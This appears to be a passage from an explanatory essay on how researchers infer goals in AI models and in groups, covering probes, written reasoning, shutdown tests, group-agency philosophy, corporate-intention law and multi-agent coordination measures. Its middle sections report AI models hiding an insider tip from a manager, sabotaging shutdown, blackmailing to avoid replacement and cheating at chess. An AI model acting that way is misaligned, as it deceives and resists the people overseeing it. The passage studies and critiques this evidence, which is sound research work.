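A further probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not build a plausible path by continuing from its own earlier guesses. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from after it. For the first five moves together, it did better with the activations from before the reasoning, but was right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, though repeating one direction would do better than that because paths often run straight. The reasoning seems to make the next move easier to read and the rest of the plan harder. The map's accuracy also fell, from about 75% to 60%.

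Editing activations gave the weakest results. The researchers made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the model or the goal, so that no move was best in both. They copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other to see whether the model would switch to the move that suited the first grid. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once changed it when the researchers copied activations at the text of the grid or just before the answer.

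Bush and colleagues showed that plans drive behaviour, but this result does not show that the map does. Copying every layer at the text of the grid replaces nearly everything the model has calculated about that grid, which is close to showing it the other grid. The failure with single layers does not prove that the map has no effect, because the unedited layers may still carry the original positions. Arghal and colleagues say that the causal link has not yet been established.

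### Does every goal have a representation?

Probing for a goal assumes there is something inside the system to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* disputes this on two grounds. Different systems, or even one system at different times, can pursue the same goal by different internal means. A system may also represent only part of what it is after. For example, if a mouse has learned to look for yellow things in a place where only cheese is yellow, a probe for "cheese" might find only "yellow". Deciding how finely to state the goal is a separate problem.

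Rajcic and Søgaard support the first point with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a probe to identify a network's task from its weights. Once they had enough networks for a reliable result, the probe did no better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect one probe to work on many separately trained networks. It is much weaker evidence against probing a single network, where the same activations can keep the same meaning across inputs, as they did in the Sokoban player.

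In an earlier attempt, Xu and Rivera trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, giving some copies feedback on every token and others on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. They used sparse feedback as a stand-in for rewards that encourage a system to look far ahead. A classifier learned to tell from the activations which kind of training a copy had received, and it also worked on copies trained on a second set of problems. This preliminary result shows that the training had a detectable effect on the activations, but not that the copies with sparse feedback pursued any goal more strongly.

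Researchers can test a method for finding a model's objective more directly when they already know the objective, because they can tell whether the method's answer is wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had teams search for an objective planted in a language model. But a method that finds planted objectives may still miss one that arose by accident, because an accidental objective may take a different form inside the model.

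### What a model writes about its reasons

Many language models write out steps of reasoning before they answer, which developers call a *chain of thought*. It is the easiest internal evidence to read, and it sometimes shows what the model intends. In one experiment, a model playing a share trader acted on an insider tip. It then wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit this, and gave its manager a different explanation. Without the reasoning, an investigator might have taken the false explanation for a mistake.

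A model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer, for example in hidden data attached to the question. Comparing answers with and without the hint showed that it often made the models switch to the answer it suggested, but their reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases.

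We can test whether written reasoning drives behaviour by changing it, as with an agent's list of steps. If a model writes that it will recommend a supplier because it is the cheapest, we can alter the price in its reasoning and see whether it still recommends that supplier. We can also change the fact that the reasoning cites, in this case the supplier's actual price, and see whether the recommendation changes. This check also applies to messages that agents send each other. As of late 2026, written reasoning is a good source of hypotheses about what a model is after, but it is not reliable enough to confirm one without other evidence.

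### Did the models resist being shut down?

A dispute from 2025 shows how such a hypothesis can be tested. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's model o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could carry on, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the same less often.

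One explanation was that the models had something like a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected a simpler one, that the models had been told to finish the problems and to let themselves be shut down, but not which instruction took priority.

The team built a similar test and read Gemini's reasoning. Whenever Gemini had received the warning and still failed to comply, it had written that it needed to complete its task or at least avoid losing its work. The researchers then changed the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and ran each version 1,000 times:

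| Instructions | When the shutdown came | Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|
| No advance warning | During the task | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | During the task | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | During the task | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | During the task | 100% |
| No statement of priority | After the task | 100% |

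The team counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately asked for the next problem, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Handing in answers early or looking at the files also counted as a failure to comply, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

The team also ran the last three versions 500 times each on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and both complied every time. With no failures in 1,000 runs, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate in exactly that situation is below about 0.3%, and with none in 500, below about 0.6%. These limits do not apply to other wordings. In Palisade's own follow-up, clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. The Google DeepMind team also found Palisade's wording less effective in its own test.

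The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against a drive to survive. If Gemini valued staying on for its own sake, finishing the maths problems should not have removed its reason to resist. The fourth row is also evidence against such a drive, because threatening to wipe the model made no difference. The Google DeepMind team accepts that a weak preference for survival could still exist if the instructions always outweighed it. The team concludes only that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure such a preference.

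Critics replied that this explanation does not resolve the main worry. A system that does not value survival can still avoid being shut down because it cannot finish its task once it is off. The same reasoning would apply to almost any task, and nobody can write an instruction in advance for every harmful step that might help with one. On this view, Gemini followed the reasoning that people had warned about, and the clearer instruction merely outweighed it.

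Defenders of the result answered that the source of the goal matters. If a model resists shutdown only because of a task someone has just given it, that person can tell it that obeying a shutdown comes first. That would not work on a model whose own lasting goal conflicted with the instruction. The two sides largely agreed about what the models had done, but disagreed about how reassuring it was that a one-sentence instruction could stop the behavior.

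They also disagreed about how unclear the original warning had been. A student who is told to hand over their pen if asked during a quiz would not normally hide it. But someone in an escape room who hears that taking a key will end the game might think that getting around this is part of the puzzle. The second comparison has some support, because in 89% of the runs where Gemini was given the warning and failed to comply, its reasoning included the thought that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge.

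The result does not explain every report of this kind. Anthropic found that most of the models it tested would blackmail an employee in a fictional company to avoid being replaced, even when they had no explicit goal that conflicted with the company's. It could not determine how much of this behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, from poor reasoning or from suspicion of the set-up.

### The comparison with talking apes

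Summerfield and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, think that research on AI *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people do not want, has repeated the mistakes of psychologists who tried to teach apes to use language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologists, some of whom raised the animals like children, noted down the most impressive examples and rarely asked how often such combinations would occur by chance.

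Herb Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could form sentences, and he recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and was a repeated request for an orange. Terrace's simpler explanation was that the apes had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted.

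Summerfield and colleagues criticize the work on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking proper comparisons, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in terms that assume intentions. For instance, researchers reported that models deliberately gave wrong answers to hide dangerous knowledge, but the researchers had instructed or trained the models to do so, so the same result would be expected from a model that simply follows instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this as good evidence. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, when they could just have been bad moves.

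They argue that the shutdown tests seem alarming largely because of the cover story. Suppose we tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, and it wavers between them. They argue that this is formally the same result as wavering between finishing a task and shutting down, but nobody would find it alarming. The Google DeepMind experiment supplied the kind of comparison they ask for by varying the instructions while keeping the maths problems the same.

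They also warn against confusing knowledge about a situation with knowledge of being in it. Models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, but this doesn't show that they know when they are being tested, as some researchers concluded. An image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether the computer it runs on is indoors. Researchers would need to interpret a probe for "this is a test" with the same caution. To show that a model acts on the information the probe finds, they would have to edit that information inside the model and see whether its behavior changed.

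Summerfield and colleagues expect the objection that a single example is enough when the worst case would be a disaster. They reply that when a tennis player calls a good serve out, we need to see more calls to know whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. More examples are needed to judge how likely the behaviour is, but one well-documented example can prove that it is possible. They also expect the objection that AI models' abilities are growing fast, while apes' abilities stayed the same, so waiting for every comparison could make a study obsolete. They concede that the analogy with apes fails here and that early publication is sometimes justified, but think that the field has favoured speed too heavily.

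One objection is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. They reply that people can at least tell a fully compliant model what to do. That helps less if the person giving the instructions wants to do harm. They also compare a model that blackmails someone in a fictional scenario to an actor playing a gangster, since the part reveals little about what the actor wants or will do offstage. But the actor's victims are acting too, whereas a model with access to a real email account could do real damage while playing a part.

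Summerfield and colleagues argue that high stakes do not justify accepting weak evidence of scheming, because the importance of a claim should not affect how we assess the evidence for it, and because weak studies damage the credibility of the whole field. People can still take precautions before the evidence is conclusive. A 5% chance that a model would sabotage its own shutdown might justify keeping it away from the shutdown controls, but would not justify claiming that the model wants to survive.

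## When does a group have aims of its own?

An investigator who wants to know a committee's aims can ask its members what they think, which is impossible with the parts of a neural network. But even honest answers may not combine into one coherent view. If the committee still acts consistently, a simple count of its members' opinions cannot explain its conduct. Philosophers disagree about whether such a group has an aim of its own or only has members with aims.

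### Three judges and one verdict

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. He does if he had a valid contract with the customer and broke it, and not otherwise.

| | Was there a contract? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

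The majority's answers contradict one another even though each judge's answers are consistent. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, the philosopher Philip Pettit calls its general form the *discursive dilemma* and argues that any group that declares purposes will face it.

Requiring more or fewer votes would not help. Suppose the judges have equal votes, use one rule for every statement, and must accept either the statement or its opposite. Two of them support "there was a contract", two support "the builder broke it" and two support "the builder owes nothing". If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three statements, which are contradictory. If two votes are not enough, it accepts that there was no contract, that the builder did not break it and that he owes damages, which is also contradictory. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002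 that groups face this problem more generally when they vote on connected questions.

Groups can escape the dilemma by giving some questions priority. In the *premise-based procedure*, the judges vote on whether there was a contract and whether the builder broke it, and the verdict follows from those votes, so he has to pay. In the *conclusion-based procedure*, they vote only on whether he owes damages, and most vote no, so he does not have to pay. The court then cannot explain why he won, since most of the judges thought there was a contract and most thought he broke it.

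### What does consistency prove?

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit infer that a group that keeps its judgements consistent must sometimes depart from its members' majority view. Under the premise-based procedure, for example, the court orders the builder to pay although two of the three judges think he owes nothing. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has a surprising degree of autonomy, and that we have to treat it as an agent to make sense of what it does. They define an agent as something that has goals and beliefs about its surroundings, and can act on those beliefs to achieve its goals.

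A group can even act on a view none of its members holds. The philosopher Lars Moen gives the logical form of such a case in *Redundant Group Agency*. We can illustrate it with a council that lets its engineers decide whether a bridge has cracked, and its lawyers decide whether a crack would oblige the council to close it. The engineers think the bridge has cracked, but that the council need not close it. The lawyers think a crack would oblige the council to close the bridge, but that there is no crack. The council follows the engineers on the crack and the lawyers on the obligation, so it closes the bridge, although every engineer and lawyer thinks it could stay open.

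This shows that we can't always find out a group's view by polling its members, but not that the group wants anything. A spreadsheet could combine the two panels' answers in the same way, and we would not say it had a goal.

The case for saying that a group has aims of its own is stronger when its earlier decisions constrain its later ones. Suppose a charity with three trustees votes in January to open a night shelter and in March never to borrow money. In June, the trustees realise that without a loan they can afford the shelter only by closing their café. One trustee supported both earlier decisions and would close it. The other two would keep it open, one because she opposed the ban on borrowing and the other because he opposed the shelter. If the charity closes the café, it carries out a plan against the present wishes of most of its trustees.

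One such choice may only show that the chairperson insists on following past decisions. But suppose the charity later lost its building and found another, then lost its main donor and found a new one. The goal of running a shelter would then predict the charity's actions better than the trustees' separate opinions would.

Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency. A group agent has flexible purposes, its members go along with it, they authorise a voice to speak for it, they construct that voice, and the group can make commitments. The discursive dilemma matters when members construct the voice, because a voice that only repeated majority votes might contradict itself.

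Pettit thinks we are justified in treating a group as an agent when we have evidence that we can deal with it as we deal with a person. A landlord can ask a tenants' association what it wants, accept its promise to end a rent strike, and complain if the strike continues. Nobody can deal with the bond market this way, and Pettit accepts that calling it an agent is only a metaphor.

Such dealings are good evidence, but a group can have an aim and refuse to talk about it, as firms that secretly fix prices do. A group may also have a fluent spokesperson but no settled aim, so we have to check whether its conduct changes after it makes a promise.

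### Is behaviour enough?

*Interpretivists* apply Dennett's test to groups, and say that a group has beliefs and intentions if we can predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. *Functionalists* also require the right inner organisation, so that a group has an intention only if something inside it does what an intention does, such as leading to suitable action.

The disagreement depends on what counts as a group's behaviour. Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, proposes that it includes anything members do that engages with something outside the group. A library team is behaving when it puts books on shelves, but its members' discussion of where the books should go is part of the team's inner workings.

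Interpretivists risk counting too many things as agents. We could roughly predict some of humanity's behaviour by supposing that it intends to warm the planet. List and Pettit can deny that humanity has this intention because they require an agent's actions to fit its attitudes, and people are also closing coal plants, which does not fit an intention to warm the planet. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen adds that a group agent must produce language that we can interpret.

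Strohmaier designed a case that meets these requirements but still poses a problem. A philosophy department fills each of its committees by drawing five names from an urn, and by chance the teaching committee and the public engagement committee end up with the same five members. The teaching committee decides to hide alarm clocks around the department to disrupt lectures. The members know which committee made the decision because they were at the meeting, but someone who only watched them hide the clocks could not tell. Even a numerical test that detected their shared goal would not show which committee had it.

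An interpretivist can reply that the committees would reveal the answer if someone questioned them. Strohmaier therefore changes the case so that each committee can dissolve itself or the other simply by intending to. At a joint session, the members agree to toss a coin. If it lands heads, each committee will intend to dissolve itself, and if it lands tails, each will intend to dissolve the other. It lands heads, and both committees immediately cease to exist.

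Both committees would also have ceased to exist if the coin had landed tails, so the result does not show what they intended. Nobody could have found out by questioning them before the toss, and afterwards neither committee existed. But the former members all remember how the coin landed. Strohmaier concludes that each committee had a definite intention that its behaviour could not reveal.

An interpretivist could say there was only one group, but the committees had different duties. Counting the members' discussion as behaviour would solve the problem, but interpretivism would then hardly differ from functionalism. A better reply is that there is no fact about which committee intended what. Strohmaier objects that the members would all give the same account of the meeting. However, they remember only a coin and a form of words. An interpretivist can accept both and still doubt that two intentions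 with identical effects were really different.

The less exotic version of the case is more persuasive. Suppose two companies have the same directors, who start visiting farms. A neighbour who wants to know which company is planning to buy land would learn more from the minutes of board meetings than from following the directors to more farms. Interpretivists can use the minutes too, as evidence of what each company is likely to do. Functionalists still have to specify which inner states count as intentions. Strohmaier suggests that an intention might have to be connected to the group's representation of itself, but he leaves the details open.

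### Can the members' aims explain everything?

In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) argues that we should not attribute a mind to a group if its members' aims already explain what it does. He accepts that majorities can be inconsistent but thinks individuals still control the outcome.

Whoever decides which questions go to a vote can steer the result. If Judge B ran the court and wanted the builder to win, he could ask his colleagues to vote only on the damages. Members can also vote against their own beliefs. Under the premise-based procedure, Judge B could vote that there was no contract, although he thinks there was one. He and Judge C would then form a majority, and the builder would pay nothing. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible outcomes, people can manipulate any voting procedure except a dictatorship.

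In his earlier paper, Moen imagines a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them don't want the party to support cuts in emissions, so they vote against the statement that greenhouse gases cause warming. The party officially denies something that every member believes. Its denial is baffling if we treat the party as an agent that tries to form true beliefs, but it makes sense once we know what the two members want.

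List and Pettit recognise that members may vote dishonestly. They suggest that a group could encourage honesty if its members admired one another for thinking about what is good for the group. Moen replies that this relies on an idealised picture of people.

Moen gives investigators a good reason to look for people who control the agenda or vote tactically before they attribute an aim to a whole group. But he explains the inconsistent majorities by inferring people's preferences from the result. He would say that Judges B and C cared most about the premises if the court orders the builder to pay, and most about the verdict if it does not. These preferences fit whatever happens, like the trivial goals we could attribute to the lawnmower, so we need separate evidence of what the judges wanted.

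Explaining a group's behavior in terms of the group can also be useful even when it could be explained in terms of the members. A farmer may correctly predict that a supermarket chain will demand lower milk prices next year without knowing which managers will negotiate, because almost anyone in those jobs would do the same. Moen accepts that it can be useful to model a group as an agent, but calls the agent a fiction. By Dennett's standard, a pattern that simplifies predictions this much is real, even if someone who knew every manager could make the same predictions without it.

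### An aim or only an effect?

People can produce the same result with or without aiming at it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people scattered around a park all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. He then imagines dancers who make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together. Searle locates the difference in their intentions, but we could also look for it by intervening, since the dancers would keep running even if the rain stopped.

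The same entry considers severe environmental damage that nobody intends, because each polluter contributes too little to intend it and the polluters are not organised enough to intend it as a group. Conversely, members of a group may not care about its aim. The United States funded physics research to win the space race, but a graduate student who benefited from the money might have cared only about a career and a mortgage.

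Markets can produce a great deal of order without a common aim. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek described how, when tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and users economise, though most of them need not know why there is less of it. If another mine closed, they would economise further. Each buyer is only trying to save money, even though together they seem to be pursuing a goal. As with the marble in the bowl, the balance can return without anything registering how far the market is from a target.

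People can all hope for the same overall result without pursuing it together. Searle imagines business graduates who have all learned from Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand that selfishness benefits humanity. Each sets out to help humanity by getting rich, but they have not joined in a common project.

The British cybernetician Stafford Beer proposed that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose was something it constantly failed to do. By this rule, if a benefits office turns away most of the people who qualify for help, its managers cannot quote a mission statement to prove that it has a different purpose.

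The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected in 2025 that the saying is obviously false. A hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients does not aim to cure only two-thirds, and New York does not run buses to emit carbon dioxide. Defenders replied that Beer never meant to count every failure and side effect as a purpose. They took the saying as advice to judge a system by its results rather than its stated aims, especially if the people in charge know about a result and do nothing to change it.

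A group can tolerate an effect without aiming at it. One way to tell the difference is to offer to remove the effect. New York would have little reason to refuse electric buses that came at no extra cost or trouble, because it gains nothing from the emissions of its current buses. But if the managers of a benefits office refused free help for people who struggled with its forms, we might suspect that they wanted to turn people away.

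The philosopher Larry Wright gave a more precise criterion in *Functions* (1973): an effect is a thing's function if the thing produces that effect and is there because it produces it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, New York has buses because they carry passengers, not because they emit carbon dioxide.

Wright's criterion can also reveal an unannounced purpose. Suppose a council introduced parking fines to keep a busy shopping street clear. The shops have since closed and few people drive there, but the council keeps the fines because it needs the money. The fines now serve to raise money, although the sign still reads "Keep clear for shoppers".

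The criterion sometimes attributes a purpose where there is none. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a hose that leaks poisonous gas and knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak continues because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its purpose. In the parking fines example, by contrast, councillors could compare the fines with other sources of income and chose to keep them. So if an effect explains why an arrangement persists, we should also find out how the effect sustains it.

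### How courts find a company's purpose

Courts face these questions when nobody in a company seems to have intended what the company did. In 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank after leaving Zeebrugge, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the company that operated the ferry. But the company's prosecution for manslaughter failed, because English law required a guilty individual senior enough to represent the company.

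The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can have intentions of its own because it has an *internal decision structure*, made up of its organisation chart and its rules for making decisions. This structure combines the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision (Fourie, 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*). For example, an engineer may recommend a new factory because it would be interesting to build, and a finance director may approve it to please the chairman. If the board then follows the company's rules and votes for the factory in order to increase production, French's account lets us attribute that aim to the company.

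Manuel Velasquez objected that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, although the corporation may shape their intentions. He later added that only individuals with conscious minds literally have intentions. We can describe a company as if it had intentions, and the law can treat it that way. The objection is serious if intention requires consciousness, but a court may only need to know whether a company's conduct was organised to bring about a result.

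French's approach is also limited in practice because a company that breaks the law may not record its real purpose in the minutes. In *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant (2024) says it had been impossible to prove corporate fraud without catching guilty individuals. She proposes finding a company's intentions in its systems, policies and practices, so that a predatory business model is itself evidence of a deliberate strategy. A bank that charges one dead customer a monthly fee may have made a clerical error, but error is a much less plausible explanation if its software charges every dead customer and the bank keeps using it after complaints.

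Bant's proposal gained some support in the High Court of Australia's decision in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered online vocational courses. Two of the judges, quoted in *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024), explain that the government paid eligible students' fees directly to training organisations. The students then owed the government the money.

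The college's staff originally phoned students its agents had recruited to check that they were suitable, and withdrew inactive ones before they went into debt. The college later removed both safeguards, and Neilson (2024), in *High Court decision a ‘game changer’ for corporate fraudsters*, reports that it did so to get more government funding.

All seven judges agreed that the college had acted unconscionably and that its chief executive was liable as an accessory, according to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* notes that the ruling did not require evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer. The college's aim was more funding, and student debt was a known risk of pursuing it. The college was responsible for exposing students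 to that risk even if it would have preferred them all to graduate.

The judges did not have to adopt a general theory of corporate intention, because they did not need to find that the college intended to harm anyone. Two of them, Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, still discussed the subject at length in separate opinions, and Gordon cited Bant's work. Two others arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis, which would bring the support to four of the seven judges.

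Bant's article attributes to the whole High Court the view that a company's systems are how it thinks and acts, which makes the Court sound more united than it was. A week earlier, in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, Bant (2024) had more carefully attributed the general theories to Gordon and Edelman.

Their approach still differs sharply from the one used in Joseph Pintarich's case six years earlier, when two judges of a lower court looked for a mental process in the tax officer who sent the letter. If the tax office had sent thousands of similar letters and kept the taxpayers' money, a court that followed Bant could have found an intention in the practice without examining any officer's thoughts. One mistaken letter would not be enough, because it does not establish a practice.

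## How can a shared aim be tested for?

A court can look for a company's aim in rules that people wrote and practices that managers chose to keep. Interacting programs may have no common rules, and perhaps nobody chose how they behave together. An investigator then has to work from what the programs do and rule out simpler explanations, such as chance or a common cause like the wholesaler's price rise that affected all five petrol stations.

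### Predicting a group as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues apply Dennett's approach to groups. They call a group a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating the members' joint actions as rational and goal-directed. To test this, they use a detailed causal model that includes every member and a simpler one that replaces several members with a single agent that has its own utility function. They link the two with a translation that matches each change to the members' situation with a change to the single agent's.

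The investigator intervenes on the members, observes what they do and translates the result into the terms of the simpler model. The investigator then applies the translated intervention to the simpler model and compares the two results. If the results match for every intervention that has a translation, the simpler model is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one. Interventions matter because a single agent could match a group by luck in ordinary conditions.

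The main example is an *actor-critic* system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only goal is to predict accurately. The actor chooses an action, and its only goal is a high prediction from the critic. Neither part has the reward itself as its goal.

Suppose such a system chooses adverts for a shop and receives a reward for each sale. A plain advert makes 20% of customers anxious, and one with a countdown clock makes 70% anxious. Anxious customers buy 90% of the time and calm ones 10% of the time. The chance of a sale is therefore

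0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

with the plain advert and 0.66 with the clock. An accurate critic predicts these numbers, so the actor chooses the clock. If we swapped the buying habits of anxious and calm customers, the chances would become 0.74 and 0.34, the critic's predictions would change, and the actor would switch to the plain advert. A single agent that wanted sales would do the same. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any such probabilities, as long as the critic predicts accurately and the actor picks the action with the higher prediction.

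Together, the actor and the critic choose whichever advert sells more, even if it works by making people anxious. An engineer who checked each part separately would miss this, because a standard method for analysing single agents suggests that neither part has any reason to influence customers' moods.

Two agents can also want the same thing without forming a collective agent. Suppose two robots can each go to a table or a piano, and lifting either object takes both robots. Moving the table is worth 1 to each robot, moving the piano is worth 2, and going to different places is worth nothing. If both are at the table, neither can do better by going to the piano alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both robots would always choose the piano, so the one-agent model is wrong if they stay at the table. It would be right if each robot chose assuming that the other would adapt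 to its choice. Whether the robots form a collective agent therefore depends on both what they want and how they take each other into account.

Jørgensen and colleagues again require that an agent's behaviour change in response to changes elsewhere, which excludes trivial goals that would fit any group. They prove that members whose rules never change cannot form an agent of this kind, so a thousand fixed thermostats in the same building would not be one.

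The proof requires the simpler model to distinguish all the situations that the group responds to. Suppose the thermostats heat more in a frost than in mild cold, but the simpler model records both as "cold". In a harsh winter, the building would seem to have changed its rule for cold weather when it had not. The theorem also shares a limitation with Kenton and colleagues' test, because programs that have stopped learning count as having fixed rules, however capable they are.

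### Five countries that vote on pollution

To show how the test could work with many members, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its level of pollution, *q*. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *Q* is the world's total pollution and *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. The interventions reduce *a* for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. The simpler model has only five agents, one for each country, with utility functions of the same form.

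A neural network was trained on 1,000 interventions to predict how changes in citizens' preferences affect countries' preferences. It was then tested on 500 new interventions, under three ways of voting. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country chooses the middle of the levels that citizens want. Under a random dictator, one citizen chosen at random decides. The table compares the model's average error, summed over the five countries, with the error from always predicting no change.

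| Voting method | Countries as agents | No change | Difference in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result mainly confirms that the network can learn the translation. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as a country's utility function, so a country that maximises the sum is an agent by construction. The median voting result is more informative, because nothing guaranteed in advance that we could model a country's voters as one agent.

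Even so, the low error is weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction that ignores the intervention is easy to beat. The model is also very flexible. It predicts each country's pollution as

*q* = α/2 − δ*Q*

where α and δ describe the country's preferences. The network can set α afresh for every intervention while δ stays fixed. It could therefore match any pollution levels at all by choosing α = 2(*q* + δ*Q*). The low error shows that pollution depends on citizens' preferences in a way the network can learn, but a network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done as well.

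A harder test would be to change preferences in every country except one. If that country is an agent, its own α and δ should stay the same as it responds to the others' pollution. The researchers use such interventions to estimate δ. How closely the countries fit a single value of δ would be better evidence of agency than the overall error.

The failure under a random dictator is also hard to interpret. Each dictator acts rationally, but nobody can predict who will win the draw. Even predicting no change gives almost four times the error it gives under the other methods, so the network may have failed because the outcomes were so noisy. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism.

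### Information that no member has alone

This test requires an investigator to propose a utility function for the group. Another approach is to look for coordination without first guessing the group's aim.

Some hallway lamps have a switch at each end and are on when exactly one switch is up, a relationship logicians call *exclusive-or*. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, one switch alone carries 0 bits of information about whether the lamp is on. The two together carry 1 bit, which is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with even odds. Information that is available only from the two together is called *synergy*. Two thermometers in the same room, by contrast, carry mostly *redundant* information, because either one shows the room's temperature.

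In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers should use these distinctions whenever they claim that a group of AI systems is more than the sum of its parts. With two sources, we can measure how much information each carries about an outcome and how much they carry together. These three numbers aren't enough to determine the four we need: the redundant information, the synergy and the information unique to each source. We therefore need an additional assumption, such as defining redundancy as the smaller of the two individual amounts. For the lamp, both amounts are zero, so redundancy is zero and the whole bit is synergy. With six or more sources, there are too many separate quantities for a full calculation.

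Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses a shortcut that compares the whole group with its parts:

*S* = I(*V*ₜ ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ I(*X*ₖ,ₜ ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *V*ₜ describes the whole group at time *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ describes what member *k* is doing, and I is the information one quantity carries about another. If *S* is positive, the group's present state predicts its next state better than the sum of what the members' states predict separately.

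Suppose two dancers each face left or right at random on every beat, but either always face the same way or always face opposite ways. Let *V* be whether they face the same way. Its present value predicts its next value perfectly, while either dancer's present direction alone does not help predict it, so *S* = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

Suppose ten soldiers all face the same way, left or right with equal probability, and keep facing that way. Let *V* be their direction. Each soldier alone predicts it perfectly, so *S* = 1 − 10 = −9. The formula subtracts the same information ten times, so the score is negative even though the soldiers are perfectly coordinated and may well share an aim. So while a positive score is evidence of synergy, a negative score does not rule it out, because redundancy can outweigh it.

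### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl tested groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. In each round, every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents did not see one another's guesses or know how many others there were. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

The game is difficult for agents that all think alike. If the target is 83 and all ten agents choose 8, the total is 80. If they all move to 9, it is 90. To reach 83, three agents have to choose 9 while seven stay at 8, but nobody can tell them which three should move.

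Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions and 200 in which each agent also received a persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. In another 200, the agents had personas and were told to consider what others might guess. In the formula, *V* was the total's distance from the target, and *X* was how far an agent's guess was from an equal share of the target.

A short game can produce a positive score by chance. To find out how often, Riedl shuffled each group's record many times and recalculated the score. One kind of shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which removes any lasting roles. Another rearranges the rounds in blocks, which disrupts how the agents' behaviour fits together over time. These shuffled records are the null models. A real score passes the usual 5% significance level if it is higher than at least 95% of the scores from the shuffled records.

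Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed when Riedl compared them with the block shuffles, though about 5% would pass by chance even if no group had any synergy. But when Riedl pooled all the groups, the result was significant (*p* < 10⁻¹⁶).

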